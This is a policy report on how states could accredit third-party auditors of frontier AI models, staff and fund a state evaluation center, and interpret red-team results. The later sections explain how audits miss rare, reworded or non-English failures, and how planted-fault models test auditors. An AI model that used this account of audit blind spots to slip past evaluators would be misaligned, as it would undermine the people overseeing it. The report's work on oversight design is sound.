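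Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting violations to the state or punish them for it. The agency may investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The act does not provide for routine inspections, so an incompetent auditor could stay on the registry for years if nobody reports it. Clients would be best placed to notice shallow work, but they may be happy with it.

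Licensed accountants must register too, but the act treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints against accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy. These provisions make it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market, although an accounting licence is no evidence that its holder understands language models.

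The registration fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the registry, but that cost could be high. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 500 auditors registered, including those who check hiring tools and chatbots, each would have to pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year to cover the full cost. With only 20 auditors, each would have to pay $250,000 to $500,000, which could drive out the small nonprofits that do much of the frontier work.

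### The commission that California dropped

SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2026 would have created a seven-member commission. With the committee's amendments, its members would have been two people from AI businesses, an accountant, an academic expert on AI safety, representatives of civil society and of workers, and the Attorney General.

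This commission would have written two tiers of standards. Auditors would have used a minimum compliance standard to judge whether a system met state law. IVOs would have used an advanced safety standard to judge whether a system substantially exceeded that minimum and reflected the best current practice.

SB 813 as Newsom signed it does not include the commission or either tier. Instead, the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An applicant has to show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and the agency must consider the applicant's staff, conflicts of interest and independence.

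The applicant also proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use, because the state will no longer write advanced standards for AI systems. Two IVOs could therefore test Larkfield's model differently, reach opposite conclusions, and both keep their designation.

The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards, lapses in cybersecurity, and anything that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. Cybersecurity matters because a thief who could not get into Larkfield's network might find its secrets on an auditor's laptop.

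Designation under SB 813 is closer to accreditation than AB 1405's registration is, but no developer has to use it. The act expressly does not require an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. Legislators who wanted an audit-based licence would have to override that clause and restore some version of the missing standards.

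### How accreditation works elsewhere

Accreditation is routine in other industries. A town that sends its drinking water to a laboratory to test for lead usually can't judge the laboratory's methods, but an accreditation body can. It sends experts to examine the laboratory's equipment and records and watch the staff at work, then accredits the laboratory for particular tests, so accreditation to test water for lead doesn't cover testing blood for viruses.

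The accreditation body must itself meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another, so the final check is by peers.

Three other standards in the family correspond to parts of an AI audit:

- **ISO/IEC 17025** covers testing laboratories. Putting 200 questions to Larkfield's model and counting the correct answers is this kind of work.
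- **ISO/IEC 17020** covers inspection bodies, which examine a particular thing and often have to use professional judgment. Deciding whether Larkfield's filters are adequate is closer to this.
- **ISO/IEC 17065** covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. A body that issued a pass or a fail for the model would belong here.

A state could use this existing system. It would have to name the accreditation bodies it trusted, because the United States has several competing ones, whereas many countries have a single national body. But accreditation shows only that a laboratory runs a test properly. An accredited laboratory could follow Larkfield's test exactly, including its rule that every refusal counts as a wrong answer, and report the same misleading 140.

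ISO standards for AI already exist, and companies sometimes advertise compliance with them. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes a management system for organizations that develop or use AI. An organization needs a policy, people with clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects, internal audits, and a routine for correcting problems. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets out what a certification body must know and do before it certifies organizations to 42001. Anthropic obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025.

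Larkfield could get a 42001 certificate too. The certifier would look for a procedure for assessing dangerous abilities, evidence that staff follow it, and a manager who reviews the results. It would not have to ask the model any questions about biological weapons. The hospital could learn from the certificate that Larkfield manages AI in an organized way, but Larkfield could still have set its threshold too high.

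### Who checks the financial auditors

Before the Enron scandal, American accountants mostly regulated themselves. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that oversees the auditors of public companies. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the firms, and can fine them or bar them from this work.

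Inspectors make annual visits to firms with more than 100 public companies as clients, and visit smaller firms at least every three years. They review the files of some completed audits, mostly ones they consider risky. The most serious kind of ordinary finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with this fault at the six largest firms:

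| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% for 2024, down from 46% the year before. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

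These percentages exaggerate how bad auditing is, since inspectors look for audits likely to have problems. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Still, all these firms were registered and had licensed staff working under detailed standards. If so many of the audits that inspectors chose lacked evidence, a state should expect plenty of poor work from AI auditors, who have no such standards. Inspectors found the weak financial audits by reading the files, since registration didn't show which ones they were.

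The latest improvement has raised doubts about the board itself. The combined rate for the four biggest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The article suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also contest draft findings in private before publication.

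The author admits this is speculation. Low rates are also not new, since the same four firms had a combined rate of 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). But outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the process confidential. A state that copied the board could avoid this problem by publishing each finding that inspectors proposed and later dropped, with the reason, after removing trade secrets and dangerous details.

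A state would have fewer audits to inspect than the PCAOB, whose inspectors see only a small part of the audits that big firms do. If three auditors examined six frontier developers a year, state inspectors could review every file.

### Virginia's study and other early efforts

As introduced in 2026, Virginia's SB 384 would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). Legislators reduced the bill to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission on technology to consider how large the risks of AI are, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and what a framework for IVOs would cost. The commission must consider a licensing scheme, and which agency could run it, only if it recommends such a framework.

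The legislature provided $25,000 for this work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The report was due on November 1, 2026, but the commission is not known to have published it by early December. A favorable report could lead to a licensing bill in 2027.

Europe is at a similar stage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a British study of whether to turn AI assurance into a profession, found the field fragmented and its work largely ad hoc. Two months later, the UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans for a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework. The European think tank interface wants the European Union's AI Office to accredit evaluators directly and to increase their number through grants and competitions.

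### The circular problem

All these efforts face the same difficulty. An accreditation body needs agreed tests before it can judge whether an auditor performs them well. Experts can agree on tests only after trying them on many real models and seeing which ones predict trouble. Auditors get that experience by working inside developers, but a cautious state would let in only auditors who are already accredited.

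The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend remain hard to build, and that experts agree on little about which risks are most important or how they might arise. If a state accredited auditors based on the tests available in 2026, it might approve people for their skill at running tests that measure the wrong things.

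The problem is less severe for some parts of an audit. Auditors have checked companies' computer security for decades, and accredited firms already do this work. Checking whether a developer ran a test on the date it claims takes ordinary skill with records. The problem is most severe for the most dangerous risks, when auditors must judge a model's knowledge of weapons, its capacity for deception and the risk of losing control of it.

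### How many auditors there are

No public register lists the organizations that can test a frontier model well, so any count is rough. Besides METR and Apollo Research, developers have named Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge of biology. A generous count of private groups with such skills might come to a dozen, and most cover one or two subjects. Accounting and consulting firms have far more staff, but few of those people have worked on frontier models.

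Six companies have promised the White House to hire an outside auditor. The table estimates how many people different rules would need full time for a year if only those six companies were covered. The estimates use Larkfield's pace of 22 models a year.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of each company | 10 people for six months | 30 |
| Embedded evaluators | 6 people at each company all year, as METR has at Anthropic | 36 |
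| Review of major new models only | 4 models per company, 8 people for six weeks each | 22 |
| Review of every new model | 22 models per company, 8 people for six weeks each | 122 |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialized workforce is a few hundred people. Suppose there are 300, and 200 of them work for developers or governments, have a conflict of interest, or don't want the job. The remaining 100 would be barely enough for the first three kinds of work, which require 88 people. Reviewing every model instead of only the major ones would raise the total required to 188.

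The totals also don't show shortages in particular subjects. If only 10 of the 100 understand biological weapons, and each audit or review of a major model needs two of them, the work would require between 11 and 12 such people. A state could have enough auditors overall and still be unable to license a model until a biological weapons specialist was available.

Conflict-of-interest rules further shrink the supply of auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers also use outside assessors to add expertise to their own testing, including to design tests for specialized fields. Under AB 1405, an auditor that designed Larkfield's biology test could not then audit it. Larkfield might already have hired the best biologists for that work, which would rule them out as auditors.

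### Ways to get started

A state could approve auditors provisionally. Brightwater, for example, might get two years' approval based on its staff and methods. During that time, a second team would review its conclusions, and no licence would depend on its audit alone. The PCAOB similarly began by adopting the accounting profession's existing standards as interim ones in 2003. Some were still in force two decades later, so provisional approval should expire automatically. Even then, officials with only three auditors to choose from will be strongly tempted to renew a poor one.

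Accreditation by specialty would make better use of existing experts. Laboratories are already accredited this way, and METR could contribute without learning about viruses. A lead auditor would combine the specialists' findings. But this approach could miss dangers that involve more than one specialty. A hacking expert might find that Larkfield's model can break into a laboratory's computers, and a biologist might find that it can design a pathogen, without either noticing that the model could use the first ability to help with the second.

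Blind tests on models with planted faults, like the one Marks and colleagues ran, come closest to solving this circular problem because they let the state measure an auditor's skill before experts have agreed on how to look for the faults. Accredited laboratories already take similar tests, in which an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results.

Suppose a competent auditor has an 80% chance of finding each planted fault and a weak one has a 40% chance. If the state plants ten separate faults and requires auditors to find seven, about 88% of competent auditors and 5% of weak ones will pass. With five faults and a pass mark of four, the figures are 74% and 9%. If auditors who fail the ten-fault test can retake it with new faults, more than 98% of competent auditors will eventually pass, but so will about 11% of weak ones.

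The method is limited because officials can plant only faults they have thought of, and auditors will study for the kind that came up last time. Good tests would also need models as capable as the ones on sale. Only the developers have such models, so the state would have to make them lend some and then guard those models carefully.

Groups could also apply for approval together as a consortium, for example METR, a university biology department and an accounting firm. The accountants would supply staff and orderly files, and the others would know what to look for. But if all the best people joined one consortium, nobody would be left to check its work, and assigning auditors at random would be pointless. The state should approve at least two consortia and bar any specialist from working for more than one on the same developer.

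Money would help with all of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's proposal that governments should fund new organizations that want to become evaluators, and should explore a licensing system for them. But someone who starts training in 2027 will not be leading audits in 2028.

A sensible first scheme would approve auditors provisionally, by specialty, and use blind tests with planted faults to decide who keeps that approval. At first, a developer's licence could depend only on the parts of an audit that people already know how to check. Auditors' judgments about weapons and loss of control could go to officials as advice until enough auditors had passed the blind tests. Until then, a dangerous model could still get a licence if its developer kept good records and officials ignored the advice.

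## What a state AI safety and evaluation center would do, and who would work there

Every audit scheme described so far needs a public office behind it. Somebody has to approve Brightwater, send it to Larkfield, read its report and notice when the report is wrong. A state AI safety and evaluation center would be that office, a public body with technical staff and up to seven jobs:

- write the standards that auditors use
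- approve auditors and inspect their work
- assign auditors and embedded evaluators to developers
- repeat a sample of the auditors' tests
- test some models itself
- receive reports of safety incidents
- advise the official who grants licences

No state had such a center in early December 2026. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed four new laws on AI developers as of August 3, two from New York and one each from Illinois and Virginia. None of them creates a body that tests models. Bills to create AI agencies of any kind made up only 0.8% of the state AI bills that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) charted.

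California has come closest to creating such a center. The first draft of SB 1047, in February 2024, would have put a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology to oversee mandatory testing, according to *A California bill proposes creating a statewide AI oversight office*. Legislators later replaced the division with a board, and Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, but the summary from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan does not mention the center. A center that does all seven jobs therefore exists only as a design, though several bodies already do some of the work.

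### Jobs that get in each other's way

If the center tests a model itself, it will find it hard to judge the model's auditor. Say the center tests Larkfield's model in March and concludes that the model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent. In April the auditor, Brightwater, concludes that it can. The center's inspectors must now decide whether Brightwater did good work. If they say it did, they imply that their colleagues missed a serious danger. If Brightwater and the center both miss the danger, the inspectors can hardly punish Brightwater for a mistake their own office also made.

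The discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act had this problem. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal center would have licensed auditors, reviewed their results, and also evaluated AI systems itself.

The center's job of approving auditors conflicts with its job of assigning them to developers. If officials have six developers to cover and only three good audit firms, they will be tempted to approve a fourth, weaker one.

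Incident reports pose another problem, because companies are more candid with people who can't punish them. American aviation addresses this by having NASA, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, collect pilots' confidential reports of near misses. Larkfield would have to report a serious incident, but it would still decide how much detail to volunteer.

The usual remedy is to split the jobs between units with separate heads. Testers would repeat a sample of Brightwater's work without knowing who did it or what the result was. Inspectors would compare the two sets of results, and outside university experts would settle disagreements. An official in another agency would decide on the licence, so that nobody at the center had to defend both an audit and the licence based on it.

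With 20 central staff, the center would struggle to keep two units separate, so it would do better to give up most of its own model testing. It would keep testers to repeat samples of tests and respond to emergencies, and they would examine perhaps two or three models a year in full to maintain their skills. The outside experts, rather than the center's inspectors, would grade the auditors of those models.

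### The nearest existing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for it in October.

The US government's center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Despite its small budget, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.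 Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

| Body | Size | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | None | Before release, by agreement |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | None | Before release, by agreement, often without safeguards |
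| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work on AI | The European Commission can demand documents, restrict a model and fine its developer | The Commission can compel it |
| New York's RAISE Act office | Opens for business in 2027 | Receives filings and incident reports; the Attorney General seeks penalties | None |
| California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A disaster agency with many other duties | Receives incident reports; AB 1 would add emergency orders | None, though AB 1 would place evaluators inside developers |

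The two offices with the most testing experience cannot make a company do anything. A British official who finds that Larkfield's model is dangerous can only tell Larkfield and the Prime Minister's office. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Britain to create a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI minister defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law.

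The two state offices have the opposite weakness. New York's office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's S. 10373, it would also accredit verifiers and review its rules for them every year, but it still would not test models. Cal OES normally deals with fires and earthquakes. Under the California Legislature's SB 53, it runs a channel for developers and the public to report critical incidents, and a confidential one for developers to submit summaries of the risks from their internal models. Until it employs people who can question those summaries, it will mainly collect what is sent to it.

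The EU AI Office is the only one of the five bodies with both enforcement powers and technical staff, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models date only from August 2026. A state would learn most from watching this office, because an audit-based licence would also need both.

### The people

The center would need people from four or five professions, and the Larkfield examples show why one profession would not be enough. Here is one way to divide the 20 central staff.

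| Skill | People | What they might catch at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 6 | Refusals counted as wrong answers in the score of 140 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | A poorly protected copy of the weights |
| Biology and chemistry | 3 | Dangerous answers that appear when someone rewords the question |
| Audit and records | 4 | The 40 drug companies exempted from the filters |
| Law | 2 | A finding that would not survive a hearing |
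| Management and security | 2 | A review about to miss its deadline |

The state would also assign four evaluators to each large developer. One might specialize in machine learning, one in security and one in record-keeping, and the fourth position might rotate among specialists.

The technical staff a state center would need can earn far more elsewhere. In 2025, frontier developers commonly advertised research engineer jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares. The UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. A senior technical specialist in California's civil service earned roughly $110,000 to $150,000.

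Drafters can unintentionally make the gap worse. New York's A. 3356 would give the state's licensing department strong tools, including subpoenas for source code and investigators with the powers of peace officers. But it would put those investigators in the competitive class of the civil service, which normally means exams and fixed pay grades, and few people leave an AI lab for those terms.

The state could get around its pay scale by exempting the center's technical jobs from it, or by employing the staff through a public university, where salaries are more flexible. The UK institute is part of a government department but describes itself as designed like a startup. Its leaders include people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so good people will sometimes accept less money if the work is interesting and they can see new models early.

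The center could also borrow staff. Federal law lets federal agencies, states and universities lend one another employees, usually for up to two years, so a state could bring in a chemist from a national laboratory. The federal center takes guest researchers as well as employees, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Borrowing from developers is riskier, because Larkfield's own engineers could hardly inspect it impartially, and a rival's engineer would see Larkfield's secrets before returning to the rival.

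Outside partners can also have ties to AI developers. In October CAISSI and the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has sold training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. A state could still use the tests, but should have its own chemists check them first. The UK institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. For the rarest skills, the safest option would probably be a contract with a university biology department that takes no money from a covered developer.

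#### Leaving for industry

People move quickly between these jobs. Eighteen people wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Cal OES benefited from this movement, but it will also lose staff to other employers.

S. 10373 would let New York's office temporarily bar verifiers' employees from joining a developer. A state should apply the same rule to its own staff and write it into the statute, since California voids most contracts that stop people from taking other jobs. A six-month wait on full pay would be reasonable. It would cost the state $115,000 for an employee earning $230,000, or about $900,000 a year if eight such employees left for developers each year.

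### A budget

The center would employ 44 people if it had 20 central staff and four evaluators at each of six covered developers. At an assumed $350,000 per person per year ($230,000 in salary, $80,000 in benefits and $40,000 for office space, equipment and travel), staffing would cost $15.4 million a year.

This estimate looks low compared with two real figures. METR has six people at Anthropic, rather than the four assumed here, and if the state matched that at every developer, it would need 56 people. The UK institute spends close to $800,000 per technical employee, if its budget is eight times the American one. That figure covers computing, grants and policy staff as well as technical salaries, but at the same rate 44 people would cost about $35 million.

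The center's computing costs depend on how many models it retests. An earlier example put the cost of testing one frontier model thoroughly at $400,000. If six developers each release four major models a year, repeating the tests on five of them costs $2 million and repeating them on all 24 costs $9.6 million. The UK institute warned that cheap tests may lead developers and officials to underestimate a model's hacking abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, a model that fails to break into a server after an hour of attempts may succeed after a hundred hours. The state would therefore learn more from a few expensive repeats than from many cheap ones.

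SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as a public computing cluster meant partly for safety testing. The center could run open-weight models there, but Larkfield would probably not put its secret weights on a shared machine.

| Yearly cost | Lean version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned evaluators | $8.4 million (24 people) | $12.6 million (36 people) |
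| Central staff | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Computing | $2.0 million (5 models) | $9.6 million (24 models) |
| Secure rooms and university laboratories | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Pay for people waiting to join industry | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |
| **Total** | **$19.8 million** | **$31.9 million** |

Both totals are consistent with the estimate by California's Legislative Analyst's Office that the AI safety commission in a proposed ballot initiative would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Neither total includes the private auditors' fees, which would come from a separate pool.

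Developers could pay for all of it, as they would under the Illinois law and A. 3356. Splitting the lean budget equally among six developers would cost each $3.3 million, which is little for Larkfield but 3.3% of the research budget of a newcomer that spends $100 million a year. A levy in proportion to size is fairer. It should apply to AI revenue or AI research spending, whichever is larger, because AB 1 would cover developers that have no revenue yet. If the amounts subject to the levy totaled $90 billion across the six companies, a rate of 0.022% would cover the lean budget. Larkfield would owe $2.2 million on its $10 billion, and the newcomer would owe $22,000.

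California would have to keep the levy close to the center's real costs. Under the state constitution, a regulatory charge above the reasonable cost of the regulation counts as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The levy should also use the previous year's figures. Otherwise the center would lose income whenever the state suspended a large developer's sales, which would give the people who advise on suspensions an incentive to advise against them.

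### Who controls the center

The federal center shows how unstable a testing body can be when it depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office. Its director lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has been standing in since. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, which some people quoted in the Associated Press story thought might bring the center more money and attention. It may, but an evaluator that can stop publishing its findings is of little use to anyone deciding on a licence.

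No statute protects the center, which is part of the trouble. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding.

A state statute could give the director a fixed term, allow dismissal only for a stated cause, and require the center to publish its methods and a summary of each finding. The governor was originally to appoint five of the seven members of SB 813's abandoned commission. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that this gave one branch too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to let each house of the legislature choose one. Members would have served four-year terms and could have been reappointed, which would have given those who wanted a second term a reason to please whoever appointed them. A single six-year term would remove that incentive.

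But a center that is independent of politicians can become unaccountable. In September, the UK Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the AI Security Institute that it had requested a meeting almost two months earlier and still had no confirmation. State law should require the center's director to appear before the legislature twice a year.

### One state, several states or Washington

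If California, New York and Illinois each built the lean version, they would spend $59.4 million a year to oversee the same six companies. Staffing would be a bigger problem than money. The earlier estimate left only 12 qualified specialists to spare, and one center's central staff, with its 12 scientists and engineers, would take all of them. Three centers would need 36, even if the states shared everything else, and they would be hiring from the audit firms they were supposed to inspect.

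A shared center with three liaison officers in each state would cost about $23 million. One precedent is the Multistate Tax Commission, which audits large companies for many states at once. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed it to operate without Congress's consent because each state could reject its rules or leave. States could set up an AI center on the same terms. A looser model is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, under which Cal OES and its counterparts in other states lend one another staff in disasters. Under a similar agreement, New York could borrow two of California's biologists for a month without creating an institution.

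A shared center would work better for establishing facts than for making decisions. States may disagree on definitions, as CSIS found, but "the filters failed on 12 of 100 requests" means the same thing in New York and Illinois. The center could test models, approve auditors and send every member state the same findings, and each state would decide for itself whether 12 failures were too many. Every member would need to keep the test questions out of public records, because developers would find them if even one state released them.

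The best argument for separate centers is that they would check one another. If a shared center made a bad mistake or came under the industry's influence, it would mislead every member at once. That risk might justify separate centers if there were hundreds more specialists to staff them. For now, it is better to have one competent center and pay a university team to look for its errors.

Relying on CAISSI would be cheaper still. It already has the agreements, models and experience, and it works with experts from across the government. A state can use its methods for free. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something dangerous.

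Relying on CAISSI's judgment would be harder. CAISSI tests by voluntary agreement, so Larkfield could decline a test just when a state most wanted the result. CAISSI also depends on an institute that has lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop. A state might not even know what a federal test covered. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISSI's official duties also include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The list doesn't mention state regulation, but this duty suggests CAISSI may not favor that either.

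#### When the test is secret

Classified knowledge is one advantage the federal government has that a state cannot build for itself. The most revealing test question about a biological weapon or a cyberattack may have a classified answer. Only federal agencies grant security clearances. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors some state officials, mainly so they can read intelligence on terrorism and cyber threats, and it could sponsor a few of the center's staff. Nuclear weapon designs fall under separate, stricter rules.

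Clearances would not solve the whole problem. Larkfield's model could pass every test the state can run, and a federal official could then tell the center's one cleared biologist that the model failed a classified test. The biologist couldn't tell the licensing official why. If the state refused the licence, Larkfield would be entitled to a hearing. Its lawyers would ask for the evidence, and nobody would be allowed to produce it. State courts rarely handle classified evidence, and a judge would have good reason to side with Larkfield.

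For most purposes the center can use substitutes. Its biologists could ask a model about a harmless microbe that is grown and handled much like a dangerous one, and other staff could test whether the model can break into a copy of an ordinary hospital network. CAISSI itself leads unclassified evaluations. Substitutes will miss some things, so a state should also ask the federal government for any warning it has. The state could then delay the licence for, say, 30 days. Meanwhile, the federal government could use its own powers against the model, as it did when it forced Anthropic's Fable off the market in June. If it chose not to, the state would have to base its decision on evidence it could show to Larkfield.

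## What a passed audit does and does not show

Suppose the state randomly assigns a competent auditor, Brightwater, to a developer, Larkfield, and Larkfield passes. The official who grants licences has a favorable report from people with no ties to Larkfield. How much the report should reassure the official depends on what Brightwater's tests can detect and how often a dangerous developer would pass them.

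### What 300 clean tests establish

Brightwater sends Larkfield's model 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model that fails on one request in 100 has a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This 1% is the upper bound at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

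*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials it takes to catch rarer failures. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 questions.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials | Chance of no failures in 2,100 trials | Trials needed to cut that chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 12% | 2,995 |
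| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 98% | 299,572 |

A clean result is therefore good evidence against a common fault but almost no evidence against a rare one. Rare faults matter because so many people use these models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. If Larkfield's model fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 and receives 50,000 of them a month, it will give about 50 harmful answers a month. Brightwater would probably have seen no failures in its 300 trials.

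An audit can miss failures that are too rare to appear in its tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. The researchers estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if the request had not yet produced one, and used the highest estimates to predict failures among up to 1,000 times as many requests. An auditor could use this method to warn of rare failures, as long as later requests resemble the ones tested.

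If the developer reports only "0%", without saying how many tests it ran, readers can't calculate a bound on the true rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that even results published with a count may not be comparable. An OpenAI result covered repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks and allowed the model 30 attempts at each.

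### Why tests are not a sample of real use

The 3/n rule assumes the trials are independent. Testers often write one request and reword it many times, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse most of the others. Kaur gives the standard correction. If the requests come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the tester divides the number of requests by 1 + (24 × 0.1), or 3.4. Brightwater's 300 requests then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

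The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will get after release. But an auditor chooses its requests rather than drawing them at random from what customers will ask. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries, the test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Nobody is known to have published a large collection of real attackers' requests, so an auditor cannot check how closely its tests match them.

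If Larkfield's model gives dangerous answers only in Turkish and Brightwater tests it only in English, Brightwater won't find the fault even in 300,000 trials. Auditors are still right to choose their tests deliberately, because an expert may find in a day a weakness that random requests would take years to expose. But an auditor who tests this way can't use the results to estimate how often the model will fail in public use.

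### When testers find nothing

As with any red-teaming, testers may fail to get dangerous help from a model because it lacks the ability, or only because they lacked the skill or time to bring it out.

An auditor can tell these explanations apart by testing its method on a model known to have the ability. Suppose Brightwater's team gets dangerous help in 90% of its week-long attempts on such a model, and mistakenly reports success in 10% of its attempts on a harmless one. If the team then fails with Larkfield's model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails nine times as often with a harmless model. If it mistakenly reported success in 85% of attempts on a harmless model, the same failure would cut the odds by only a third. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models with known abilities, but almost none publish how well their testers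 do on them. Kaur also warns that a week of attacks in which each attempt builds on the last counts as one trial, however many messages the team sends.

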